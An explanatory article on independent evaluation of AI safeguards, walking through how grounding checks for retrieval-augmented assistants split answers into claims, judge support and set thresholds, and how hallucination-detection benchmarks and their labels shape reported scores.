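# Independent Evaluation of AI Safeguards: Grounding Checks and Human Review

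## What are grounding checks and human review, and what makes an evaluation independent?

Grounding checks and human review are safeguards meant to stop an AI system's errors before they cause harm. A grounding check is software that compares an answer with its source documents and flags, blocks or corrects any claim the documents do not support. Human review requires a person to approve, correct or reject an output or action before it takes effect. Companies that sell AI systems often cite both when a customer asks what happens if the system gets something wrong. An evaluation tests whether these safeguards work as the seller claims, and it is independent if someone other than the seller controls it.

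Grounding checks are usually used with a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model, the kind of AI that writes text, learns from public data up to some date, so its training data doesn't include a company's private files or this week's prices. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the manual for one such check, describes how RAG fills this gap. Software fetches the relevant documents and gives them to the model, which answers from them.

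### One question, from the documents to the customer

Suppose a bank runs such an assistant. Its fee schedule lists a $10 monthly fee for a checking account, a 1% charge on international transfers and a 23.99% charge for late credit card payments. A customer asks for the transaction charge on a credit card. The example comes from *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the manual for a check that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells, though Amazon's version has no human reviewer.

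First, search software retrieves the passages from the bank's documents that look closest to the question, in this case the fee schedule. If it retrieves last year's schedule, the grounding check cannot catch the mistake, because the check compares the answer only with the retrieved passages.

The model then drafts an answer stating that the transaction charge is 23.99%. In the schedule, that number applies to late payments, and the schedule gives no transaction charge for credit cards.

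The grounding check comes next. Amazon's takes the source text, the customer's question and the draft, and returns one score for grounding and another for relevance, since a draft can be faithful to the documents and still not answer the question. How a check calculates its grounding score differs from product to product. The bank sets a threshold for each score. If the threshold is 0.7, the check treats any draft that scores lower as a hallucination and replaces it with a stock message. The bank can also set the check to report without blocking, but then the customer still sees the wrong charge and the bank only gets a record of it. AWS also warns that when the assistant sends its answer piece by piece as the model writes, an irrelevant answer can reach the customer before the check has marked it.

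After the grounding check, a reviewer, perhaps a clerk, sees the draft beside the fee schedule and can send it, change it or reject it. If the clerk gets only flagged drafts, an error that the check missed goes to the customer without anyone having read it. Sending the clerk every draft avoids this but gives them far more to read. The customer then receives the answer, often with no fee schedule to compare it against.

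### Grounded is not the same as true

An answer is grounded if the supplied documents support every claim in it. A grounded answer can still be false, because the documents themselves can be wrong. AWS describes its check as testing whether a response is "factually accurate based on the source", and a buyer who reads this quickly may overlook "based on the source" and assume the check tests whether the response is true.

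One of Microsoft's examples shows how much the check depends on its sources. A customer asks for the current interest rate, the assistant answers 5%, and the source gives 4.5% as of July 2024. The check marks 5% as ungrounded and, if its correction feature is on, changes the answer to 4.5%. If the rate has risen to 5% since July 2024, the safeguard has replaced a true answer with a false one while working as designed. Microsoft therefore tells users to keep their sources accurate and up to date. This is the buyer's responsibility, and the check's scores don't measure whether the buyer has done it.

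*From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) measured how often grounded answers were also correct in four systems that answer questions from stored records of earlier conversations. The study's own system gave fully grounded answers to 77.7% of the questions, and answers that were both grounded and correct to 73.2%. For SimpleMem, another of the four, the figures were 82.3% and 73.6%. SimpleMem therefore led by 4.6 points on grounding, a difference that was not statistically significant, but by only 0.4 points when answers also had to be correct. Omission accounts for some of the gap between grounding and correctness, since an answer can stick to the source but leave out part of what the question asked for.

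Poor sources account for more of the gap in systems that search the open web. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) scored four chat assistants on whether their sources supported their answers, then scored them again counting only credible sources. The two scores differed for every assistant.

A tester can separate grounding from correctness by judging single claims instead of whole answers. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a test of answers about places, checks whether each claim could have come from the supplied brief and, separately, whether it is correct. The brief recorded 79 restaurants, so a wrong claim about restaurants counts as a reading error, while a wrong claim with no basis in the brief counts as invention. The distinction matters when fixing a model, because a model can use its documents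 accurately and still be unreliable when it goes beyond them.

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed as models have moved from narrow tasks to open-ended writing, according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). An older scheme calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it can't be verified from the source. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) instead uses "extrinsic" for content with no basis in the model's training data. It also counts the true answer that Google was founded in 1998 as a hallucination when the source gives 2001. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, criticizes earlier surveys for conflating hallucination with factual error. Two products that advertise the same hallucination rate may therefore be counting different things.

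### Measuring a check

A yes-or-no check can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. If 50 of 1,000 draft answers are ungrounded, the base rate is 5%. The check might flag 40 of those 50, along with 95 grounded answers.

| | Check flags it | Check passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded answer | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives, or misses) | 50 |
| Grounded answer | 95 (false positives, or false alarms) | 855 (true negatives) | 950 |
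| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the check raised a flag. Every common measure of a check is some combination of these four counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (recall, sensitivity) | Share of real errors that the check flags | 40 ÷ 50 | 80% |
| False alarm rate | Share of good answers that it flags | 95 ÷ 950 | 10% |
| Precision | Share of flagged answers that really contain an error | 40 ÷ 135 | about 30% |
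| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | (40 + 855) ÷ 1,000 | 89.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the catch rate and the share of good answers passed | (80% + 90%) ÷ 2 | 85% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and catch rate | 2 × 40 ÷ (2 × 40 + 95 + 10) | about 0.43 |

Accuracy is the most familiar of these measures and the easiest to misread. A check that never flags anything would be right about all 950 good answers and score 95%, higher than the working check's 89.5%, while catching no errors. Its balanced accuracy of 50% and F1 of zero would show the problem. The catch rate has the opposite weakness, because a check that flags every answer would catch 100% of the errors but be unusable.

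Precision and F1 change with the base rate even when the check stays the same. Suppose a tester runs the same check, with the same catch rate and false alarm rate, on 1,000 answers of which half are ungrounded. It now flags 400 ungrounded answers and 50 grounded ones. Precision rises from about 30% to about 89%, and F1 from 0.43 to 0.84, while balanced accuracy stays at 85%. A buyer who reads "F1 of 0.84" in a brochure and expects most flags to be right will be disappointed if errors are rare in the buyer's own traffic. So a published F1 or precision means little without the test's base rate.

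Raising the threshold on a check like Amazon's blocks more ungrounded answers but also more good ones, so a catch rate and a false alarm rate apply only to the threshold at which they were measured. F1 can't identify the best threshold because it doesn't account for how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, which will differ between a hospital and a shoe shop.

The catch rate for human reviewers is calculated the same way. A clerk who stops 40 of 50 bad drafts has a catch rate of 80%.

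### Testing the safeguard and testing the product

Suppose the bank withholds every flagged draft. Customers then see 865 answers, 10 of them ungrounded, or about 1.2%. An outsider who tests only the finished assistant might find that 1.2% but couldn't tell whether the grounding check was responsible, because a model that made very few errors could produce the same figure with no check. Looking at what reaches customers is enough to test the product, but testing the safeguard requires seeing the drafts before the check acts on them, together with its verdicts.

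Tests of the final output and tests of individual components can each miss failures that the other would find. In *VITAL*, a method for validating AI in drug development, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) warn that a plausible final output can conceal bad retrieval or ineffective human review. They therefore treat human review as a control that needs validating as part of the workflow, and its presence alone does not lower a system's initial risk rating. In an example from their interviews with 18 specialists, a system for choosing clinical trial sites may read the trial's requirements correctly and retrieve the right enrolment history, but still rank the sites badly because the handover between the two steps dropped the sites' current capacity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for judging one component in isolation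 and drawing a conclusion about the whole system.

At a June 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), researchers from Google DeepMind and Microsoft both observed that evaluations focus on models and neglect the complete systems around them.

### Who runs the test

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places evaluators on a spectrum from first-party (in-house) to second-party (under contract) to third-party (independent). For safeguards, it helps to distinguish further among outsiders, because a competitor, a customer and a government ministry have different interests.

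A company that evaluates its own AI model has a conflict of interest because it also wants to sell the model. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) acknowledges that several AI companies' studies of their own models are sophisticated and commendably open, but argues that no improvement in method can remove this conflict. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this conflict puts on safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

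Yet sellers' tests are valuable because the seller sees the actual system and its traffic, including the questions customers type and the drafts the check blocked. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, judged that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones at that time, though unlikely to be sufficient alone. It also reported an argument from industry that companies may examine themselves less thoroughly if they are forced to publish their self-examinations.

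A competitor has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them, but also a reason to describe them harshly. When competitors assess each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, each may instead have a reason to be lenient, because it knows the other will evaluate it too.

An evaluation firm paid by the seller faces the same temptation as a financial auditor to please its client. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists payment by the evaluated company among evaluators' conflicts of interest. Contract terms can reduce the temptation. UMass Chan Medical School assesses companies' systems for a fee, and its terms, *Independence and Safeguards*, make no fee depend on a favorable finding and fix the scoring criteria before anyone looks at the system's outputs. The company may correct facts but does not control the ratings, though it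 can still choose a different evaluator next time.

The buyer suffers the consequences of errors and owns the documents that matter, so its interests are the closest to a user's. But testing costs money, and Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that buyers commonly rely on published results instead. A manager who has signed the contract may also not want to learn that it was a mistake.

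Academics and nonprofit groups depend on publishing, which favors openness and perhaps also striking results. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. The outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously, but only the developers could report authoritatively on matters such as the origin of training data. The study looked at social impact rather than safeguards, but the division of labor is likely to be similar. Evaluators that take no company money can still rely on companies. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, accepts no funding from AI companies but makes significant use of free access to their models.

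Governments are the only ones on the list that can order a test. Some also run tests. The US standards agency NIST has started a program that evaluates models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Governments are usually short of expertise and staff. At the National Academies workshop, Daniel Ho of Stanford called external oversight essential but noted that federal agencies often lack the capacity to audit. NAAIMES (2026), a network through which nine countries and the European Union develop shared testing methods, calls third-party evaluators crucial.

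An evaluation is independent when neither the safeguard's seller nor a competitor controls who designs it, which cases it includes or whether the results are published. The evaluator's identity alone doesn't make it independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets further conditions, including the means to repeat the test later and independence from whoever supplies the computers. It cites a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and was credited as a co-author. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the published record shows no Kenyan role in running the models. A buyer who tests a grounding check on questions the vendor picked is in an even weaker position, because the buyer contributes little except time.

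## How does a grounding check decide that an answer is supported?

A full grounding check has six steps. The software splits the answer into claims, finds the passages relevant to each claim, judges whether those passages support it, and combines the verdicts into a score. It then compares the score with a threshold and blocks, flags or rewrites an answer that fails. Some products leave out a step or merge two.

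One of Microsoft's examples makes the steps easy to follow because only one digit is wrong. In the source, a company's latest product is SuperWidget v2.2, but in the assistant's answer it is v2.1. Suppose each text also has a second sentence. The source then reads "Our latest product is SuperWidget v2.2. SuperWidget v2.2 runs on Windows and macOS." The answer reads "Our latest product is SuperWidget v2.1. It runs on Windows and macOS."

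### Splitting the answer into claims

Ragas is an open-source toolkit for evaluating RAG systems. *Ragas* (2023) describes a method in which a language model turns each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. The SuperWidget answer would probably become three statements: the latest product is v2.1, it runs on Windows, and it runs on macOS.

Google's grounding check treats each sentence as a single claim, so a sentence that is only partly right counts as ungrounded. Google Cloud's manual, *Check grounding with RAG*, gives the example "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975", which is ungrounded because the year is wrong, even though the names are correct. The check skips sentences that assert nothing, such as "Here is what I found."

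HHEM, a model from the AI company Vectara, doesn't need the response to be split up. It takes the source and the entire response and returns one score.

The pronoun in the second sentence causes trouble for any check that splits the answer into parts. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small open fact-checking model, assumes that each sentence makes sense on its own, but notes that most sentences starting with a pronoun don't. The source supports "It runs on Windows" when that sentence is checked alone. If the software first replaces "It" with "SuperWidget v2.1", the source no longer supports the sentence, because it covers only v2.2. Depending on how the answer is split, the source supports two claims out of three, one out of two, or none.

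Splitting an answer into claims can also drop a condition. If a bank's assistant correctly says that domestic transfers are free but the software extracts the claim "transfers are free", the check will flag the answer as unsupported.

Splitting text into individual facts also increases the number of checks. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that break down into 26 to 41 facts each. Checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 judgments per biography. *MiniCheck* instead trains a model to consider every fact in a sentence at once, and found that splitting sentences further was unnecessary for good accuracy.

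### Finding the passages

The application usually gives the check the passages it retrieved for the answer, and the check must identify which ones are relevant to each claim. Google Cloud accepts up to 200 passages of 10,000 characters each and returns the portions that support each sentence. It advises customers to split large documents into smaller pieces and label them with details such as author and title.

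A grounding check can correctly judge a sentence to be supported but cite the wrong passage. In one of Google's examples, an answer about the film *Titanic* includes the sentence "It was released in 1997." The cited passage discusses the film and the ship but doesn't give a release date. Another passage does, so the sentence is grounded, but a reviewer who followed the citation wouldn't find the evidence. The wrong citation may only be an error in the manual.

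Outdated documents cause a more serious failure. *MiniCheck* compares a claim with each document separately, setting *M*(*D*, *c*) to 1 if document *D* supports claim *c* and 0 if it doesn't. The final verdict is the highest of these values, so a claim passes if any one document supports it. Suppose the search also fetches last year's announcement, "Our latest product is SuperWidget v2.1." If the answer repeats that claim, the check passes it, even though the current announcement contradicts it. *MiniCheck* has no separate verdict for contradiction because contradictions were rare in its test data.

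The same rule produces false alarms when a conclusion depends on several documents. If one announcement dates v2.1 to March 2025 and another dates v2.2 to March 2026, then "v2.2 came out a year after v2.1" is correct, but neither document supports it alone. Joining the documents into one text solves this. *MiniCheck* allows it as an option, and AWS evaluates all the sources in a request together. But joining them doesn't settle which announcement is current unless the text includes dates and the model uses them.

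### Judging support

The method that takes the least computation is text matching, which measures how much of the answer's wording also appears in the source. *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems* (Trautmann, Ostapuk et al., 2024) tested a version that looks for shared runs of 21 characters. The sentence "Our latest product is SuperWidget v2.1." contains 19 such runs, and 17 of them also occur in the source, so a threshold loose enough to allow for paraphrase would pass it. On a test set of legal answers, half left intact and half subtly altered by a language model, text matching was fast but about as accurate as random guessing.

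A second method uses a classifier trained on entailment. Developers train a fairly small model on many pairs of texts, each labelled for whether the second text follows from the first, so that it can score new pairs. The page for the first version of HHEM, Vectara's *hallucination_evaluation_model*, includes pairs that show the advantage over text matching. "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny" and "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg" share every word, yet the pair scores close to 0. "A man walks into a bar and buys a drink" and "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub" share almost no words but score 0.61, above the suggested cut-off of 0.5. That score is too high, since the man may not drink what he buys, and it may not be alcoholic.

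The errors a classifier catches depend on its training pairs. For *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 wrote documents in which a fact follows only from two sentences taken together, then wrote versions with one of the two missing. The incomplete versions taught the model to reject a claim when half the evidence is absent. The paper shows why this matters with an interview about airline delays. A summary states that airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control and that experts disagree. But the expert in the interview accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labor one. A model has to combine both speakers' remarks to detect that the interview doesn't support the claimed disagreement about weather.

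The third method uses a second language model as a judge. The software sends it the source and the claims and instructs it to decide which claims the source supports. Such a judge needs no special training data and can explain its verdicts, but it is slower and costs more. Trautmann and colleagues timed a single request to GPT-4o at 2.2 seconds per answer. A chain of three requests, which extracted claims from both the source and the answer before comparing them, took 26.1 seconds and was slightly more accurate. Another tool they tried sends the entire source again for every claim. Models have changed since 2024, but with the same model, a method that makes more requests will still cost more.

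Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reports a similar gap. Its classifier took 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card, while Ragas using GPT-4 took up to 35 seconds. Vectara sells the classifier, so it had a reason to choose a slow competitor. *MiniCheck*, whose model is free, reports that the model costs one four-hundredth as much to run as GPT-4.

Vectara raises two further objections to language models as judges. A judge may share the blind spots of the model it is judging, and it may change without notice when its maker updates it. When Vectara repeated a published test of GPT judges with the same prompt, precision and catch rate nearly swapped values, and it suspects updates were the cause. A classifier's scores can also change between versions. A summary of the film *Boyhood* that added unsourced credits for directing and writing scored 0.98 on an early version of HHEM and 0.26 on a later one. A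 buyer who runs an open classifier on its own computers can at least choose when to change versions.

Developers can combine methods. An older Ragas manual describes replacing the judge with the open version of HHEM while still using a language model for the splitting.

### From verdicts to a score, and from a score to an action

The current Ragas manual, *Faithfulness*, defines the score as the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. Splitting the SuperWidget answer into three claims and leaving its pronouns unchanged gives a score of 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. Google Cloud describes its score as a loose approximation of the same fraction. In its manual, a two-sentence answer that wrongly adds Brad Pitt to the cast of *Titanic* scores 0.54.

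A threshold of 0.7 would stop the SuperWidget answer. But if the assistant added seven more correct claims, the score would rise to 9 ÷ 10, and the same wrong version number would pass. Averaging makes an error harder to catch in a long answer. One method tested by Trautmann and colleagues avoids this by giving the whole answer the score of its worst sentence, but this increases false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 2% of good sentences, it will flag about 18% of error-free answers that are ten sentences long, assuming its mistakes are independent. Google's check can also return a score for each claim, so a customer can write its own rule.

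Most of these scores treat a claim that the source contradicts like one that the source never mentions. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, separates the two, in a design for AI agents that investigate computer failures at Oracle, the software company. Leaving aside its weights for different kinds of evidence and a category for complementary findings, the score is

*S* = *G* ÷ (*G* + *U* + *ρX*)

where *G* is the number of grounded claims, *U* the number of unsupported ones and *X* the number of contradicted ones. The penalty *ρ* lies between 0 and 1. At 0.80 or above, the report goes out. Between 0.65 and 0.80 the system rewrites it, and below 0.65 it investigates again, which can cost ten to a hundred times as much as a rewrite.

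Oddly, a contradicted claim never lowers the score more than an unsupported one, and usually lowers it less, because *ρ* cannot exceed 1. If the judge marks "v2.1" as unsupported, the SuperWidget answer scores 0.67 and the system rewrites it. If the judge marks it as contradicted and *ρ* is 0.5, the score is 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.80, and the system returns the answer with the error in it.

AWS lets customers set any threshold from 0 to 0.99. Its launch post, *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024), used 0.85 for grounding and 0.5 for relevance, while the current manual suggests 0.7 for both as a starting point in conversational uses. These numbers are hard to compare because AWS now has two versions of the check, Classic and Standard, which can score the same answer differently.

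The Classic version, which is the default, lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. The Standard version allows for both. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* recommends Standard to customers whose strict check blocks too many valid answers. A customer can switch to Classic by accident, because updating the settings without naming a version resets the check to Classic. This changes the scores but not the threshold.

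Strict checks can block many true statements. NashNova Research's *AgenticFinBench* (2026) used an AI auditor to check financial answers from 18 AI agent setups, first for support in the material each agent had retrieved and then for truth. The auditor judged between 43% and 91% of the unsupported claims to be true, depending on the setup. For example, one agent correctly gave a standard definition of the cost of capital without looking it up.

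If the score falls below the threshold, the customer's software can withhold the answer or show it with a warning. Microsoft's correction feature, still in preview, would instead change v2.1 to v2.2 in the SuperWidget answer, leaving no visible sign of the assistant's mistake.

### What the makers document

The manuals for the three cloud services describe the check's inputs and outputs, but not the model that makes the judgment. An outsider can read how MiniCheck was trained and rerun its test, but can study Amazon's check only by sending it examples. Some of the limits below come from Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* and Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*.

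| Check | What it compares | What it returns | Documented limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock (AWS) | The response with all sources joined | Grounding and relevance scores | Sources 100,000 characters, question 1,000, response 5,000; Classic supports only English, French and Spanish, and no conversational uses |
| Azure (Microsoft) | An answer or summary with its sources | A yes-or-no verdict, or an explanation in a slower mode | Sources 55,000 characters, text and question 7,500; questions of at least three words; English only |
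| Check Grounding (Google Cloud) | Each sentence with up to 200 passages | Support score and citations, with a default citation threshold of 0.6 | Passages 10,000 characters each; answer 4,096 words and periods |
| HHEM-2.3 (Vectara) | The response with its source | Score from 0 to 1; 0.5 used as the cut-off in Vectara's tests | 11 languages |
| MiniCheck (*MiniCheck*) | Each sentence with each document | Score with a default cut-off of 0.5 | Assumes one document is enough and each sentence stands alone |
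| Ragas (Ragas) | Each extracted claim with the retrieved text | Share of claims supported | Depends on the model that extracts and judges the claims |

### Long documents and conversations

Amazon's 100,000-character limit is roughly 16,000 English words, which a long contract or technical manual can exceed. The customer must then decide what to leave out, and if the omitted part contains the evidence, the check will flag a correct answer.

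A source can fit within the length limit and still get an unreliable verdict. HHEM's open version is based on a model trained mostly on short texts, and Vectara found that it generally caught fewer errors as sources grew longer, although on one set of meeting transcripts it caught more. Vectara was comparing it with the commercial version it sells, which performed better.

The software can also fail on text within its documented length limit. In a post on Microsoft's support forum, *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, the customer J C (2025) reported that Azure's check returned "true" for a text of 750 characters and "false" for one of 751. The documented limit was 7,500, and the customer got an error message only above that. Microsoft's support staff confirmed the bug in April 2025 but had no date for a fix. A wrong verdict is worse than an error message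 because the customer's software will act on it.

Conversations are difficult to check because people leave words out. After reading about SuperWidget, a customer might ask "On macOS?" and the assistant might reply "Yes, it does." Software can't compare that reply with a source until something restores the missing subject and verb from the earlier messages. The two-word question is also below Azure's minimum length. A developer can have a model rewrite the exchange as full sentences before the check runs, but any mistake the model makes will carry over into the claim being checked.

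### Why a copied error passes

Suppose the company has released v2.2 but its product page still lists v2.1 as the latest version, and the assistant repeats what the page says. The software extracts the claim, finds the matching sentence and correctly judges that the sentence supports the claim. The answer gets a perfect score and goes to the customer. In MiniCheck's notation, the verdict depends only on the document *D* and the claim *c*, so the actual product can't affect it. With any checking method, a claim copied exactly from the document passes most easily, even if the document is wrong.

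*AgenticFinBench* documents a real case in which a user asked an agent about the second chapter of *The Intelligent Investor*, Benjamin Graham's book on investing. The agent replied that inflation had averaged about 3% a year from 1915 to 1970. The agent had retrieved someone's reading notes, which gave that figure. The book gives about 2.5% for that period and assumes 3% for the future. The audit classed the claim as grounded because the notes supported it.

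Across the 18 setups, the audit recorded 231 claims that were grounded but false, out of about 233,000. The true number is probably higher, because the auditor looked for further evidence mainly where the retrieved material was thin or contradictory. The auditor found the inflation error only by checking the figure against the book as well as the notes. A company's neglected product pages may also contain more errors than the sources these agents found.

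## How is a grounding check tested, and how well do such checks score?

Testers run a grounding check on a benchmark, which is a collection of answers with their source documents, each answer labelled as supported or unsupported. The check classifies the answers without access to the labels, and the testers count how often its results match them. The labels record only whether the documents support the answer, so the benchmark scores below don't show whether a check catches errors copied from a faulty source.

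Whoever builds a benchmark decides where its errors come from, who labels them and how much text each label covers. Any of these decisions can change a check's score by more than the difference between rival products' scores.

### Natural or manufactured errors

Finding unsupported answers in a model's ordinary output takes a lot of reading, so many testers make their own by changing a few words in a good answer or telling a language model to write a bad one. Half the answers in HaluEval, a widely used benchmark from 2023, are correct, and the other half are wrong ones that GPT-3.5 wrote on request. Trautmann and colleagues also used a language model to alter legal answers. *RAGTruth*, from 2024, contains nearly 18,000 answers that six models wrote from documents without being told to make mistakes, and people marked the errors.

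In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University measured how much the origin of the errors matters. They trained a small language model to detect HaluEval's errors, and it scored an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval answers it had not seen. When they trained and tested the same model on question-answering data from *RAGTruth*, its F1 was 67.1%, and on TRIVIA+, their own benchmark of natural errors, it was 66.3%.

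A lower base rate could cause part of such a drop, since it affects F1 but not the catch rate or the false alarm rate. The false alarm rates below follow from the precision, catch rate and accuracy that Chen and colleagues published. The judge in the lower rows is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written prompt and no special training.

| | HaluEval | *RAGTruth* | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the errors | Written on request | Natural | Natural |
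| Share of answers with an error | 50% | about 18% | about 35% |
| Trained detector: F1 | 99.6% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| Trained detector: catch rate | 99.3% | 70.0% | 77.2% |
| Trained detector: false alarm rate | 0.1% | about 9% | about 30% |
| Untrained judge: F1 | 82.5% | 61.7% | 69.4% |
| Untrained judge: catch rate | 87.2% | 85.6% | 82.1% |
| Untrained judge: false alarm rate | about 24% | about 21% | about 29% |

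The trained detector missed almost no errors on HaluEval but 30% of those on *RAGTruth*. The judge performed about equally well on both, and its F1 fell by 21 points mainly because *RAGTruth* contains fewer errors. So manufactured errors mostly inflate the scores of checks trained on the same kind of errors.

The likely reason is that text written on request has a recognizable style. When Chen and colleagues plotted the answers so that similar texts sat close together, HaluEval's wrong answers formed a separate cluster, while the natural errors were mixed in with the good answers. A detector can learn to recognize that style without comparing the answers with a document.

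Test sets with manufactured errors also have unreliable labels. A model prompted to write a wrong answer sometimes writes a right one, and the answers labeled correct may contain unintended mistakes that nobody checked for. *HalluMix* (2025), another benchmark, argues that earlier benchmarks are often synthetic and focus too much on short answers extracted from a text.

Natural errors also have to be selected. To save annotators' time, Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. The 35% in the table is therefore not the error rate that users of those models would see. Subtle errors may also be underrepresented, although the detectors did about equally well whether the word overlap was low or very low.

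### Who decides what counts as an error

For TRIVIA+, 18 annotators compared each sentence of an answer with its source and marked it as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to the length of the sources, which run to as many as 94,000 characters. They collected up to six labels for each sentence and used the majority label.

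Wrong labels lower the score of even a perfect check. If one label in ten is wrong, a perfect check scores about 90%, and a check that scores higher has probably learned the annotators' mistakes.

Having a language model write the labels is cheaper, but it can make a check look far better than it is. Chen and colleagues replaced the human labels with those of their untrained judge, then scored a second judge that differed mainly in having three worked examples in its prompt. The second judge's F1 was 69.2% against the human labels and 92.9% against the machine's labels, although its verdicts were the same in both cases. A vendor that labels a test with one model and evaluates a similar model on it can therefore report inflated scores without intending to mislead.

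Human labels can also be wrong on a large scale. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reexamined 2,675 answers from the *RAGTruth* test set. A language model picked out 1,546 answers where it disagreed with the original labels, and two of the researchers then read each one. They found at least one error in 676 answers where the original annotators had marked none. In one case, the source reported that an illness had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer gave "100 passengers and 5 crew." In another, the source named a plaintiff as Joe Doe and the answer called him John Doe.

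The relabelling multiplied the number of answers with an error by 1.68, raising their share from about 35% to nearly 60%. Flagging the 100 passengers would have counted as a false alarm under the old labels but as a correct detection under the new ones.

The new labels are biased too, because a language model chose which answers got a second reading. Errors that both the model and the original annotators missed are still labelled clean. The researchers spot-checked 70 of the answers the model had passed over and found more than 98% of the labels accurate, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. The researchers' own detector, which came first in the test, was also built from a language model, so labels that a language model helped to find are likely to favour it.

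Stricter labels can change how well a commercial check scores. Yu and colleagues ran Vectara's check at its recommended threshold of 0.5, and it caught 60.8% of the answers with an error in their relabelled set. They also ran it on RAGTruth++, a set of 408 *RAGTruth* answers in which another team had raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. It caught only 26.9% of the answers with an error in that set, although every answer it flagged did contain one. The two sets also differ in content, since RAGTruth++ leaves out the answers that turn database records into prose.

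### Material the check has not seen

A check can score well on a benchmark by learning features of the benchmark itself. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), researchers at Samsung, report a clear case in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They used AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

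ReDeEP, a leading method at the time, scored 0.73 on *RAGTruth* answers from one model. But 86% of that model's answers written from database records contained an error, compared with about half of its other answers. The Samsung team therefore tried a rule that flags every answer written from database records and passes all others, without checking their content. It scored 0.71. Within each kind of task, where the rule gives every answer the same verdict, ReDeEP scored between 0.40 and 0.64.

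They then trained or tuned ReDeEP and four other methods on *RAGTruth* and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.55, which is close to guessing. All five methods use the internal activity of the model that wrote the answer. Commercial checks use only the text, so the result doesn't directly apply to them, though any trained detector could learn the same kind of shortcut.

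More recent results are better but still uneven. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a separate model read each finished answer with its source, and trained a simple classifier on that model's internal activity. Four versions of this detector, trained only on *RAGTruth*, scored from 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's questions and answers, 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogues, and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. The weak result on dialogues is easy to explain, since *RAGTruth* contains none. But *RAGTruth* does contain summaries, so training on one dataset's summaries was not enough for the detector to do well on another's.

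A customer's documents can also differ from a benchmark's in length. Chen and colleagues tested six detectors on TRIVIA+ and found F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.74 when the source was under 1,000 characters, but between 0.50 and 0.62 when it was over 5,000. Five thousand characters is about two pages, and Amazon's check accepts sources twenty times as long. The older *RAGTruth* questions couldn't have revealed the problem, because their longest source is 2,800 characters.

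### Whole answers or single claims

A test can count an answer with one false claim among ten as one bad answer, or as one bad claim and nine good ones. The base rate of bad items is therefore much higher in a test on whole answers than in a test on individual claims. A test on whole answers also gives a check full credit for flagging a bad answer, even if the check flagged it because of a harmless sentence.

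The choice can also mean testing a product on a task it was not designed for. MiniCheck is designed to judge one sentence at a time. When Rathmayr and colleagues used a small version of it to score entire *RAGTruth* answers, its AUC was 0.66. A larger version has a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on single claims from *RAGTruth*. The models and measures differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the length of the text, but a buyer who saw only the first figure would get a very different idea of the product from one who saw only the second.

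Tests that require a check to point to the error are the hardest. Yu and colleagues compared the characters that each detector marked with those that people had marked. Their own detector scored an F1 of 84.5% for whole answers on the relabelled test, but 47.5% for locating the errors. LettuceDetect, an open detector, fell from 68.1% to 41.9%. Yu and colleagues' detector tended to mark whole sentences where only a few words were wrong, which lowers precision but might not matter to a clerk who has to reread the sentence anyway.

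### Where to set the threshold

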